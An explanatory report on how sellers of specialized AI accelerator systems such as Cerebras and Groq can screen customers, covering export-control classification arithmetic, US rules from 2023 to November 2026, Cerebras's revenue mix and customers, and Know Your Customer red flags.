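# Customer screening by sellers of specialized AI accelerator systems

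## What a seller can learn from selling a system and from renting it out

A specialized AI accelerator is a processor built almost entirely for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for computer graphics but suit many kinds of parallel calculation. Nvidia sells most GPUs, and a smaller group of companies makes alternatives. Some of these companies build very large chips, and others design mainly for inference (using a finished model to answer requests) rather than training (creating the model). These companies tend to offer both on-premises systems, which are complete machines sold for a site the customer owns or controls, and hosted access, in which customers use machines over a network while the maker or a cloud company keeps and runs the hardware.

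Customer screening means checking who a customer is, who owns it, what it intends to do, and who its own customers are, if it has any. Banks have long had to do this. Since 2023, researchers and US officials have proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power do it too, reasoning that anyone who trains or runs a powerful AI model has to get the computing power from somewhere. A customer that buys its own machines does not go through a cloud provider's checks, but it does have to sign a sales contract. Whether the seller could screen that customer depends first on what the seller can learn about it.

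### Two kinds of machine

Cerebras Systems, a California company whose shares have traded on Nasdaq since May 2026, makes the best-known wafer-scale system. Chipmakers normally print many identical circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it into separate chips. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, adds wiring between the circuits, and includes spare parts so that the processor can route around the flaws that any piece of silicon that large will contain. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary*, part of the registration statement for its share offering, lists 900,000 computing cores and 44 gigabytes of memory on its current chip, and puts the chip at 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200. The main purpose of the design is to put memory on the processor itself, because a GPU generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from separate memory chips. A wafer with its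 own memory can skip much of that traffic.

The buyer gets each wafer inside a CS-3, an appliance with its own power supply, cooling and networking. Several CS-3s can be connected, and the software treats them as one computer. *Cerebras vs Nvidia* (2025), by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the historical price at about $2 million a unit and lists US national laboratories among the early buyers.

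Groq, also based in California, built the standard example of a system designed mainly for inference. Its first-generation chip has only about 230 megabytes of memory, so a large language model has to be spread over hundreds of chips in several racks. Matching the memory of one Cerebras wafer would take roughly 190 of these chips. Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, schedules each chip's work in advance, removing most of the waiting that slows other designs.

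The difference matters a little for screening. A Groq system is poorly suited to training, so the seller can infer that the buyer will probably not use it for that. But Cerebras advertises that customers can switch between training and inference on the same machines, so a buyer that truthfully describes an inference project at the time of sale can turn to training a year later without ordering anything new.

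### Who makes them and how they sell

Cerebras remains independent, but Groq's position is less clear. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and other senior staff. Groq said that the license was non-exclusive and that its cloud service would continue. Even so, Nvidia, whose GPUs have been the main target of US chip controls, can now also use the leading inference-first design.

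Three other makers were independent, privately held companies at the start of 2026, and each sells differently. SambaNova sells whole racks and runs a hosted service. Tenstorrent sells cards, workstations and servers, some of them at list prices on its website. d-Matrix makes an inference card that many customers receive inside servers from other manufacturers, including Supermicro. Tracking a card that fits in a shipping box is a different task from tracking a CS-3, and differences in sales route probably matter more for screening than differences in chip design.

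Google has been the large exception. For years it kept its tensor processing units (TPUs) in its own data centers and only rented them out. In November 2025, press reports described talks with Meta about placing TPUs in Meta's own facilities. The next month Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips, told investors that the AI developer Anthropic had ordered billions of dollars' worth of finished TPU racks from it. TPUs now reach at least very large customers as hardware, and in Anthropic's case the seller was Broadcom. A rule that places duties on "the seller" would have to specify whether that means Google or Broadcom.

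### Why customer checks began with cloud providers

Sellers of advanced chips already work under export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules cover the export of goods, software and technology from the United States, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. For some items and destinations, the exporter needs BIS's permission, called a license, unless an exception applies. Whether a license is needed often depends on the end user, the party that receives and uses the item, and on the end use, the purpose it serves. The end user may not be the buyer named on the invoice, and the end use may not be what that name suggests.

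Controls of this kind developed around shipments. For years, a company in China that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could rent time on the same chip in a data center in another country, because only data crossed a border. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed closing that gap with customer checks like those banks use. Cloud companies would verify customers above some threshold of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They also argued for starting with the cloud because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time, which a company cannot do once it has shipped a machine.

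BIS took up part of the idea in a rule it proposed in January 2024. The *Risk Factors* section of Cerebras' registration statement describes two duties under the proposal. US providers of rented computing infrastructure, and their resellers, would have to verify the identity of foreign customers. Certain providers would also have to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign person uses the service to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In April 2026, Cerebras was still tracking the rule as a proposal and was not certain that it would apply to its business. BIS has since addressed remote access through a separate interim final rule of November 2026, which a later section covers.

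A cloud provider that bills by the hour or by the amount of text generated knows how much computing power a customer uses and when that use jumps, even where contracts or encryption keep it from looking at the work itself. If the customer buys its own system instead, the provider loses this information and the ability to cut off access. Buying also makes it easier to stay under a reporting threshold, because a developer that owns four-fifths of its capacity and rents the rest looks to the cloud provider like a customer a fifth of its true size. This can happen without bad faith, since large AI developers mix owned and rented machines for ordinary reasons of cost.

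### What the maker sees on each route

A specialized accelerator can reach its users in five main ways, and Cerebras uses at least four. It sells systems for customers' own sites, runs its own service called Cerebras Cloud, offers that service through the marketplaces and gateways of other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, and operates large clusters for some customers. The fifth way, through a reseller or a server manufacturer, is more typical of companies that make cards.

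The table below shows what the maker can ordinarily observe when it sells a system and when it rents one out. The entries depend on who signs the contract and who runs the machine, and a particular contract can let the maker observe more or less than the table shows.

| Route | Before the deal | During use | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale for the customer's site | The buyer's name, ownership and stated purpose; quantity; delivery address | Little, unless the buyer shares operating data or asks for help | Repairs, spare parts, software updates and repeat orders, for as long as the buyer wants them |
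| Sale through a reseller or server maker | The intermediary; the final buyer only if the intermediary names it | Usually nothing | Warranty claims, if they come back to the maker |
| Hosted access run by the maker | Account and payment details; much more for a large negotiated contract | Volume, timing and often the model in use; sometimes the data | Usage records; the maker can close the account and still has the hardware |
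| Access through a partner cloud | The cloud company; seldom its users | Total load if the maker runs the machines; otherwise what the partner reports | Billing totals |
| System the maker operates at the customer's site | The same as in a direct sale | Scheduling, load and the condition of the machines | Nothing once the operating contract ends, while the buyer keeps the hardware |

A direct seller of large systems is fairly well placed to learn about a customer before the deal. A customer can open an account with a hosted service in minutes, and Cerebras expects many of its cloud customers to be startups on usage-based or short contracts. Selling several CS-3s takes longer, because the parties must negotiate price and delivery and prepare a site that can supply the power and cooling. Cerebras also installs the systems in the customer's building, so its staff know how many machines there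 were and where they stood on the first day. A cloud provider has no reason to learn about its customers' premises, and a card maker that sells through distributors doesn't get this chance to see where its products are installed.

After delivery the positions reverse, as Cerebras' accounts illustrate. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for January to March, records all hardware revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer, generally at shipment or delivery. Of the $82.8 million in revenue from cloud and other services that quarter, the company recorded $82.3 million gradually, as it provided the service. Most of the seller's work on a hardware sale is over once the system ships, while a service keeps the seller and customer in contact for as long as the customer pays.

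Software could in principle keep the seller informed after a sale. Cerebras offers a program, both in the cloud and for on-premises systems, that combines several systems into one computer and handles scheduling and telemetry (automatic reports on how the machines are running). But telemetry collected in the customer's building need not leave it. The company markets on-premises systems to national laboratories, defense organizations and government-backed AI programs with a promise of "complete control over data, performance, and operations". The buyers most willing to pay for their own machines often want no outside monitoring, for reasons that may be legitimate. A seller that required continuous reporting would take away some of the control these buyers are paying for.

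In the arrangement in the table's last row, the maker runs a system that the customer owns. The maker sees much of what a cloud provider sees during use, and it also knows the site. But the customer can end the arrangement and keep the machine.

Partner clouds are harder to place because the term covers two arrangements. In the first, users reach Cerebras's inference service through another company's marketplace, but their requests can still run on machines Cerebras operates, so Cerebras at least sees the load. In the second, Amazon Web Services (AWS) will put Cerebras systems in its own data centers, beginning with a multi-year lease, according to Cerebras's description of terms signed in March 2026. Under the lease, Cerebras would own hardware in a building AWS controls, serving users whose accounts AWS holds.

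### Cerebras and its two largest customers

Few makers publish enough data to measure any of this. Cerebras does, because it went public in 2026 and had to disclose where its money comes from.

Two organizations in the United Arab Emirates supplied most of Cerebras's revenue in 2024 and 2025. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, accounted for 85 percent in 2024. In 2025 its share fell to 24 percent, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, accounted for another 62 percent, according to Cerebras. The company treats the two as related parties for accounting purposes, so in effect one group of connected buyers supplied 86 percent of its $510 million in 2025 revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, Cerebras identified its largest customers only as A and B, which were again related to each other and accounted for 63 and 11 percent of revenue. Customer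 A's share of unpaid bills at the end of 2025 matches the figure Cerebras gives elsewhere for MBZUAI, so A and B are almost certainly MBZUAI and G42.

Screening looks easy here because a seller could cover most of its revenue by getting to know two customers, while a bank or a cloud company may have millions. The US government has already looked closely at those two, since Cerebras needed export licenses to ship to them. That history falls under advance approval of buyers.

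A seller can be almost certain who is buying a system and still not know who will be using it in two years. A university that spends more than $300 million in a year with one hardware company may use all that capacity for its own research or share it with partners, and the sales figures don't show which. G42 has its own cloud business, through which it could rent capacity to others.

The accounts also show how easily a commercial record can mislead on this point. In its final prospectus, Cerebras (2026) explains that "customers" ordinarily means end customers, but in the audited financial statements it means the parties the company invoices directly. Revenue by region also follows the billing address. *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026), from the data site Stock Analysis, lists $282.7 million of the 2024 total of $290.3 million under the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi group, accounted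 for 85 percent of the total, or about $247 million. Less than $8 million was billed outside the United States, so at least $239 million of the revenue from G42 must have appeared in the accounts as American. The same calculation for 2025 gives at least $116 million from G42 and MBZUAI together.

Nothing about this is improper. G42 and Cerebras had built a group of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy in US data centers, and when Cerebras announced the first one in 2023, it said it would operate the machine itself, under US law. This arrangement is the last route in the table and one of the better ones for screening. Still, a compliance officer who sorted customers by billing address would have classified most of Cerebras's 2024 business as domestic. Some export rules avoid this problem because they are based on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

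### The move toward hosted access

Screening buyers covers only the systems a company sells, and those sales have been a falling share of revenue at Cerebras. Stock Analysis gives the annual split, and the first-quarter figures come from the quarterly report. For the second quarter, Cerebras (2026) announced revenue of $180.1 million, of which $126.0 million came from cloud and other services and about $54 million from hardware. *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports the third-quarter figures from the company's November filing.

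| Period | Hardware ($ million) | Cloud and other services ($ million) | Cloud and other services, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 212.0 | 78.3 | 27% |
| 2025 | 358.4 | 151.6 | 30% |
| First quarter 2026 | 110.6 | 82.8 | 43% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 54.1 | 126.0 | 70% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 68.9 | 141.9 | 67% |

Hardware sales are uneven, so a single large delivery could reverse the table's shift toward cloud services for a quarter. But the contracts already signed also point toward cloud services. Cerebras reported $26.1 billion of agreed future revenue at the end of the third quarter, a significant part of which comes from OpenAI, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*. OpenAI's agreement is for a service, with a commitment to 750 megawatts of inference capacity that Cerebras is to provide over several years.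 In June, S&P Global (2026) found that analysts also expected the cloud business to drive most of the company's growth.

The revenue split partly exaggerates and partly obscures the shift, because "cloud and other services" covers more than hosted access. Cerebras also includes support for machines that customers own, the operation of those machines, help with building models, and data-center costs that it passes on to certain customers. Part of the table's cloud and other services revenue therefore comes from on-premises systems.

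Revenue can shift toward the cloud well before the machines do, because a system that Cerebras sells counts once, in the quarter of delivery, though it may run for years, while a system that it rents out produces revenue every quarter. The balance sheet allows a rough check. Between the start of 2024 and March 2026, Cerebras sold about $681 million of hardware. At the ratio of cost to price in the two quarters for which the quarterly report gives both, that hardware cost between $400 million and $475 million to make. The company's own data-center and computer equipment stood at $292 million at cost in March 2026, with another $295 million of assets of all kinds under construction. These categories do not match exactly, since each includes things other than CS-3s. But it seems likely that buyers owned more Cerebras computing power than Cerebras did that spring, and that Cerebras would soon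 own more than they did.

There is still demand for owned machines. Wheatley reports that Andrew Feldman, chief executive of Cerebras, told analysts in November 2026 that he saw an opening "particularly on the hardware side", because GPU buyers face long waits and higher costs. A service contract can also come to include hardware or other assets. OpenAI helped finance the build-out with a $1 billion loan, which Cerebras can repay in cash or in other forms, including computing capacity, hardware and transfers of assets.

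The move toward hosted access mostly helps screening as long as Cerebras is the host, because the company can measure a customer's use and cut it off. About 90 percent of Cerebras's property and equipment by value was in the United States in March 2026, so a foreign customer of the service will often be using a machine that never left the country. Export rules about shipments barely apply to such a customer, which is the gap that Egan and Heim identified, so screening has to rely on checks by the cloud operator. OpenAI and AWS are American companies, and whether a duty to screen should cover domestic customers is a separate question.

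A seller learns less about users when another company hosts its systems. Besides the AWS agreement, Oracle is to offer Cerebras inference from its own cloud in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Microsoft has signed a deal, though few details are public. If these arrangements follow the AWS pattern, users will hold accounts with Amazon, Oracle or Microsoft, and Cerebras will know roughly as much about them as a card maker knows about its distributor's customers.

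## Working out which export rules apply to a system

Before a seller can screen a buyer, it has to know which rules cover the product. The EAR list controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entries that matter most for AI hardware are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain those chips. The seller itself normally classifies the product, then checks the destination and the buyer against the license requirements for that ECCN.

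The EAR also apply to many machines that were never in the United States. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, shipping a chip made in Taiwan with US technology to a third country can require a US license. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS kept the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips. A maker therefore can't avoid classification by assembling its systems abroad.

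### How BIS measures a chip

BIS first set performance limits for AI chips in October 2022. It replaced them a year later in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), having learned that some chips outside the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The current limits use two quantities. The first is total processing performance:

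TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the larger number going into the multiplication. Makers usually count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so the seller can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. The seller adds up the figures for all the processing units on the chip and uses the highest TPP if the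 chip works at several bit lengths.

The second quantity is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die area used to calculate performance density is measured in square millimeters. It includes every logic die (a piece of silicon that computes) made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in nearly all advanced chips. Without a density limit, a buyer could get around the limit on total processing performance (TPP) by combining many smaller, efficient chips.

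| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI GPUs. An exclusion also applies to chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers. This exclusion could matter to a company like Tenstorrent, which sells workstations as well as servers.

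### Three chips, with the arithmetic

Nvidia's H200 is the easiest to classify. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second and notes that this figure assumes sparsity. Neural networks contain many zeros, and a chip that can skip multiplications by zero finishes sooner, so makers often include the skipped operations in the advertised rate. BIS counts only dense operations, with nothing skipped. Nvidia's sparsity feature doubles the rate, so the dense figure is 989.5 trillion, and the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Someone who used the advertised figure by mistake would get 31,664.

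Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for its current wafer, or 125,000 trillion operations per second. At 16 bits that gives a TPP of 2,000,000. The headline figure comes without a dense equivalent, but the design of the chip allows an estimate. Each of the 900,000 cores can do eight 16-bit multiply-accumulate steps per clock cycle, at roughly 1.1 billion cycles per second:

900,000 × 8 × 2 × 1.1 billion ≈ 15,840 trillion operations per second

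15,840 × 16 ≈ 253,000 TPP

This is about an eighth of the advertised number. Cerebras designed its cores to skip zeros, so that number very likely assumes they can skip seven of every eight multiplications.

Groq's first-generation chip has no such gap because its ratings do not assume sparsity. Groq rated the chip at 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 188 trillion at 16 bits. These ratings give TPPs of 6,000 and 3,008, and the export rules use the higher figure.

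| | Cerebras wafer | Groq, first generation | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, dense | About 253,000 (estimate) | 6,000 | 15,832 |
| TPP from the advertised figure | 2,000,000 | 6,000 | 31,664 |
| Die area (mm²) | 46,225 | About 725 | 814 |
| Performance density, dense | About 5.5 | About 8.3 | About 19.4 |
| Paragraph | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

All three chips fall under 3A090.a whichever figure the seller uses. The eightfold difference for Cerebras matters when a rule adds up TPP across many machines, as part of the November 2026 rule does. One BIS technical note requires the seller to use the highest rate the manufacturer claims, but another counts only the dense rate for chips that process both sparse and dense data. The second note is more specific and should take precedence, but a reseller that has only a brochure can't apply it. Makers could easily fix this by publishing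 the dense TPP of every product.

### Where the formulas fit badly

By the dense estimate in the density column, the Cerebras wafer has a lower performance density than Groq's older chip and falls below the 5.92 line, even though TSMC makes the wafer with a much newer process. Its density is low because about half of its area holds memory. The formula counts all of that area, since the memory and processor share the same silicon. A GPU's separate memory chips are not logic dies, so they add nothing to the area.

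This makes no difference for the wafer, since its TPP is more than 50 times the 4,800 limit. But if Cerebras cut the wafer into its 84 repeating blocks and sold each as a chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,000 and the same density of 5.5, which would put it in the lower tier, 3A090.b. A smaller accelerator with a lot of on-chip memory gets the same lenient treatment.

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 stays outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b at any performance density, even if the maker links many of them into one machine. An array of 1,000 chips at 1,500 TPP each would total 1,500,000 TPP, about as much as 95 H200s. BIS's separate end-use controls on supercomputers in D:5 countries could cover some of these arrays, but a seller elsewhere would get no warning from the classification. None of the large makers appears to design for this gap, though it would suit inference systems better than GPUs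 because inference systems already spread one model over hundreds of chips.

### From the chip to the complete system

A complete system is simpler to classify because entry 4A090 has no performance formula of its own. It covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip meeting the 3A090 limits. A CS-3 with one wafer, a rack with dozens of Groq chips and a single accelerator card are all classified by the chips they contain. Adding more chips doesn't move the system to a stricter category.

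Many systems also have features that other ECCNs cover. Nearly every server encrypts data, for example, and encryption products have their own entries. To keep such systems under the AI controls, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine ECCNs in October 2023. A server that belongs in an encryption entry and contains a controlled chip goes into that entry's .z paragraph, and the AI chip rules still apply. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule covers these .z items as well as 3A090 (except separately sold high-bandwidth memory), 4A090 and the associated software and technology.

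A company that installs someone else's card in its servers therefore has to rely on the card maker for the TPP, even though it is the one exporting a controlled computer. A company like Cerebras, which designs both the chip and the system around it, has all the information it needs. Classification is probably the screening step that such a seller can do best, because it depends on the product and hardly at all on the buyer's honesty.

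### A limit on memory that on-chip memory avoids

In January 2026 BIS added a second set of technical limits for exports to China and Macau. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept existing license requirements but changed how BIS reviews applications. BIS previously presumed it should deny them, but it now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must meet several other conditions, including customer checks covered in a later section.

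BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. By AMD's ratings, the MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set the limits just above the MI325X. The H200's advertised performance figure assumes sparsity, and using it would give a TPP of 31,664, which would exceed the limit.

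DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and it includes high-bandwidth memory. Bandwidth is how quickly data moves between the memory and the processor. Limiting it makes sense for a GPU, which has to fetch the model's numbers again for each new piece of text. An H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 69 times a second. This limits how fast it can answer a single user, even if it could do the arithmetic faster.

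Specialized accelerators often don't use DRAM. Groq's first chip and the Cerebras wafer use on-chip SRAM, which is faster but bulkier than DRAM. The Federal Register text defines total DRAM bandwidth as the bandwidth between the chip and DRAM chips, so on-chip SRAM doesn't count toward it.

| | Cerebras wafer | Groq, first generation | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip or main memory used for the model | 44 GB SRAM | 0.23 GB SRAM | 141 GB DRAM |
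| Bandwidth of that memory (GB/s) | 21,000,000 | 80,000 | 4,800 |
| Bandwidth that counts toward the 6,500 limit | None from SRAM | None from SRAM | 4,800 |
| TPP below 21,000? | No | Yes | Yes |

Groq's chip falls within both numerical limits even though its memory is about 12 times as fast as the DRAM limit allows. Only the TPP limit excludes Cerebras's wafer, because the DRAM limit doesn't affect it. Cerebras can connect external DRAM to a CS-3 over a network link, but the link carries about 150 gigabytes per second, far below the DRAM limit of 6,500.

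The DRAM limit doesn't measure how fast a chip can serve a model, which is presumably what BIS cares about. A limit on the bandwidth of whatever memory holds the model would treat the two designs alike. In the rule's defense, a Groq chip has only 230 megabytes of memory, so a buyer would need about 300 of them just to hold that 70-gigabyte model. BIS also limits how much a Chinese buyer could collect by capping the total computing power of each product that goes to China and Macau at half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers.

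The January 2026 rule provides a better source of technical data than the brochure. Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must test samples and confirm the TPP and memory figures. BIS requires this only for applications that seek case-by-case review, but a similar test would settle the question about Cerebras's dense figure.

### Why a foundry may presume that a chip is controlled

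Sellers of AI hardware undergo a form of screening too. Cerebras, Nvidia and most of their competitors design chips but have a foundry such as TSMC make the silicon, which either the foundry or a separate packaging company mounts in a finished package. Foundries and packaging companies also export chips, so they need to know each chip's export classification. For a long time, they mostly relied on what the designer told them.

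The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. In its January 2025 rule, BIS concluded that this test was too easy to abuse. It explained that chips with fewer transistors could still reach the 3A090 thresholds, and that a customer could order a die just under the transistor count and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could also bar the foundry from examining the design files. BIS wrote that the risk of designers misstating a chip's performance "is not hypothetical", citing persistent attempts by Chinese and other buyers to use intermediaries and shell companies.

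So BIS reversed the burden. If a foundry or packager wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers. The January 2025 rule gave it three ways to rebut this:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer supplies a data sheet or statement showing that the chip is below the limits.
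- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list makes the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS considered a chip with a transistor count below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Groq's first chip is an exception, with about 26.8 billion transistors and a TPP of 6,000. A truthful count could rebut the presumption for this chip, giving the foundry less reason to look further. The chip would still legally be a 3A090.a item, since rebutting the presumption doesn't change what it can do. Transistor counts work better for GPUs, which tend to be larger and more recent.

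Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The original list had 33 names, including Cerebras, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Alphabet, but not Groq, SambaNova, Tenstorrent or d-Matrix. Authorized designers get a temporary, lighter status. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, have no parent company in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the period in which designers can hold this status without applying for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that, only designers that have applied for approval can hold it, and it lasts only 180 days from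 the application.

For these authorized designers, the foundry must complete a vetting form and report to BIS every quarter on what it sold and to whom. The form covers matters such as whether the designer is a real business, whether it appears on a government screening list and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" counts as a red flag, which the foundry must investigate before it continues. This is already a form of customer screening by a seller. BIS put the duty on foundries because there are so few of them, and it could make a similar argument about companies that sell complete AI systems. But a foundry checks other chip companies, often over years of repeat orders, and only has to learn what the chip is, while a system seller also has to find out who will use the machine.

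The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to rebut. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) reduced the options for chips from designers in countries where advanced AI chips need a license. Morrison Foerster adds that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and that the location of the ultimate parent can also matter. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, that BIS sharply cut back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through shell companies in third countries. The article also describes concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers could lose business. A small chip designer in Singapore probably now has to get BIS approval or accept that its foundry will treat an advanced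 chip as controlled, even if the chip is unrelated to AI.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, and it doesn't cover an item that is already a complete computer under 4A090. A company selling finished systems classifies them using its own measurements.

### Where the system is going and who owns the buyer

Once the seller has classified the system, it can work out whether it needs a license. The rules have changed often. In October 2023, BIS required a license for 3A090 and 4A090 items going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for some close partners. D:1 lists countries of national security concern, D:4 covers missile technology and includes the United Arab Emirates, and D:5 covers arms embargoes and includes China. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement worldwide for the most powerful chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that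 it would not enforce the extension, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it and restored the earlier country groups.

The same rule added five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes these as places with an unacceptable risk that chips will end up with someone else, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. The rule has an exclusion for buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, but a seller using it still has to establish who the buyer is and report to BIS.

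A system also needs a license, wherever it is going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This headquarters test stops a Chinese company from avoiding the rules by opening a subsidiary in, say, Germany. The table applies the location and headquarters tests to a system containing a 3A090.a chip.

| Delivered to | Headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent | License needed? |
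|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | No |
| Germany | China | Yes |
| Malaysia | Malaysia | Yes |
| Malaysia | United States | No, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
| United Arab Emirates | United States | Yes |
| China | United States | Yes |

Other controls can still apply where the table has "No". BIS keeps a list of specific companies, and selling many items to them requires a license. The November 2026 rule also requires a license when the seller knows that a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of remote access to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. In the "Yes" rows, advance approval can replace individual licenses for some buyers.

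Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in China can get case-by-case review if it and the exporter meet the conditions. Strangely, if the company wants the same chips for its data center in Germany, BIS starts from a presumption of denial. Perhaps BIS finds it easier to enforce conditions on direct exports from the United States to a known site in China. The seller needs to know both the delivery address and the buyer's ultimate parent company to predict how an application will go.

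### An order to follow through the later steps

An invented order, which later sections also use, shows how these rules work together. A US company agrees to sell eight of the specialized accelerator systems it makes. Each system contains one processor with a TPP of 2,000,000, so the order totals 16,000,000 TPP. The buyer is a Malaysian-owned data center company headquartered in Malaysia, where it will install the systems at its own site. It plans to use some of the capacity and rent out the rest.

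The 2,000,000 TPP figure is assumed to be dense. It happens to match the TPP calculated from one CS-3's advertised performance, but by the dense estimate above, it would take about eight CS-3s to reach it.

Each processor is far over 4,800 TPP and falls under 3A090.a, so each system belongs in 4A090 or a matching .z paragraph. Malaysia is one of the five countries, so the seller needs a license, and the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers doesn't apply because the parent is Malaysian. If a US company owned the same data center, the seller could ship without this license and report the sale to BIS. If the Malaysian company wanted the systems at a site in Germany, neither the destination test nor the headquarters test would require a license.

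The order appears to pass the headquarters test if the buyer is Malaysian-owned, but so far the seller has only the buyer's word for that.

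## Checking who the buyer is and what the system is for

In many export sales, the seller can rely on what the buyer says. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's official "Know Your Customer" guidance, allows this unless something about the deal looks wrong or a specific rule requires more. Checking a buyer therefore involves both collecting statements and looking for reasons to doubt them.

The seller usually starts by comparing the names of everyone involved with the government's lists of restricted parties, then traces the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent and confirms where the system will be installed. Next, it gets a signed statement of who will use the system and for what. It then looks into any red flags, decides whether to ship, apply for a license or refuse, and files the paperwork. Exporters have to keep these records for five years, according to PolicyRisk.

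### What the seller may take on trust

A red flag is anything unusual that suggests the item may be going to the wrong user, use or country. BIS's standard list includes a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer that offers cash for a very expensive item when the terms call for financing, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The seller has no general duty to verify the customer's statements unless there is a red flag, in which case it has to ask questions and then reassess all the information. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller can drop the deal or send BIS everything it knows, often as a license application, and wait.

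A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge" of a violation. The EAR's definition, which NYU Compliance & Enforcement quotes, covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded or willfully avoided facts. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a test of what a reasonable person would know, but the "high probability" wording remained, so carelessness alone does not count as knowledge.

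Deliberate ignorance is not a defense. Under the guidance, a seller may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a company needs a way for a worried engineer or salesperson to reach someone who can stop a shipment.

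The guidance does not itself change the EAR, but published red flags matter in enforcement because a seller will struggle to argue that it did not understand a warning sign BIS had already described. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected BIS to use its May 2025 guidance this way and to bring cases on the theory that the seller was aware of a high probability of a violation.

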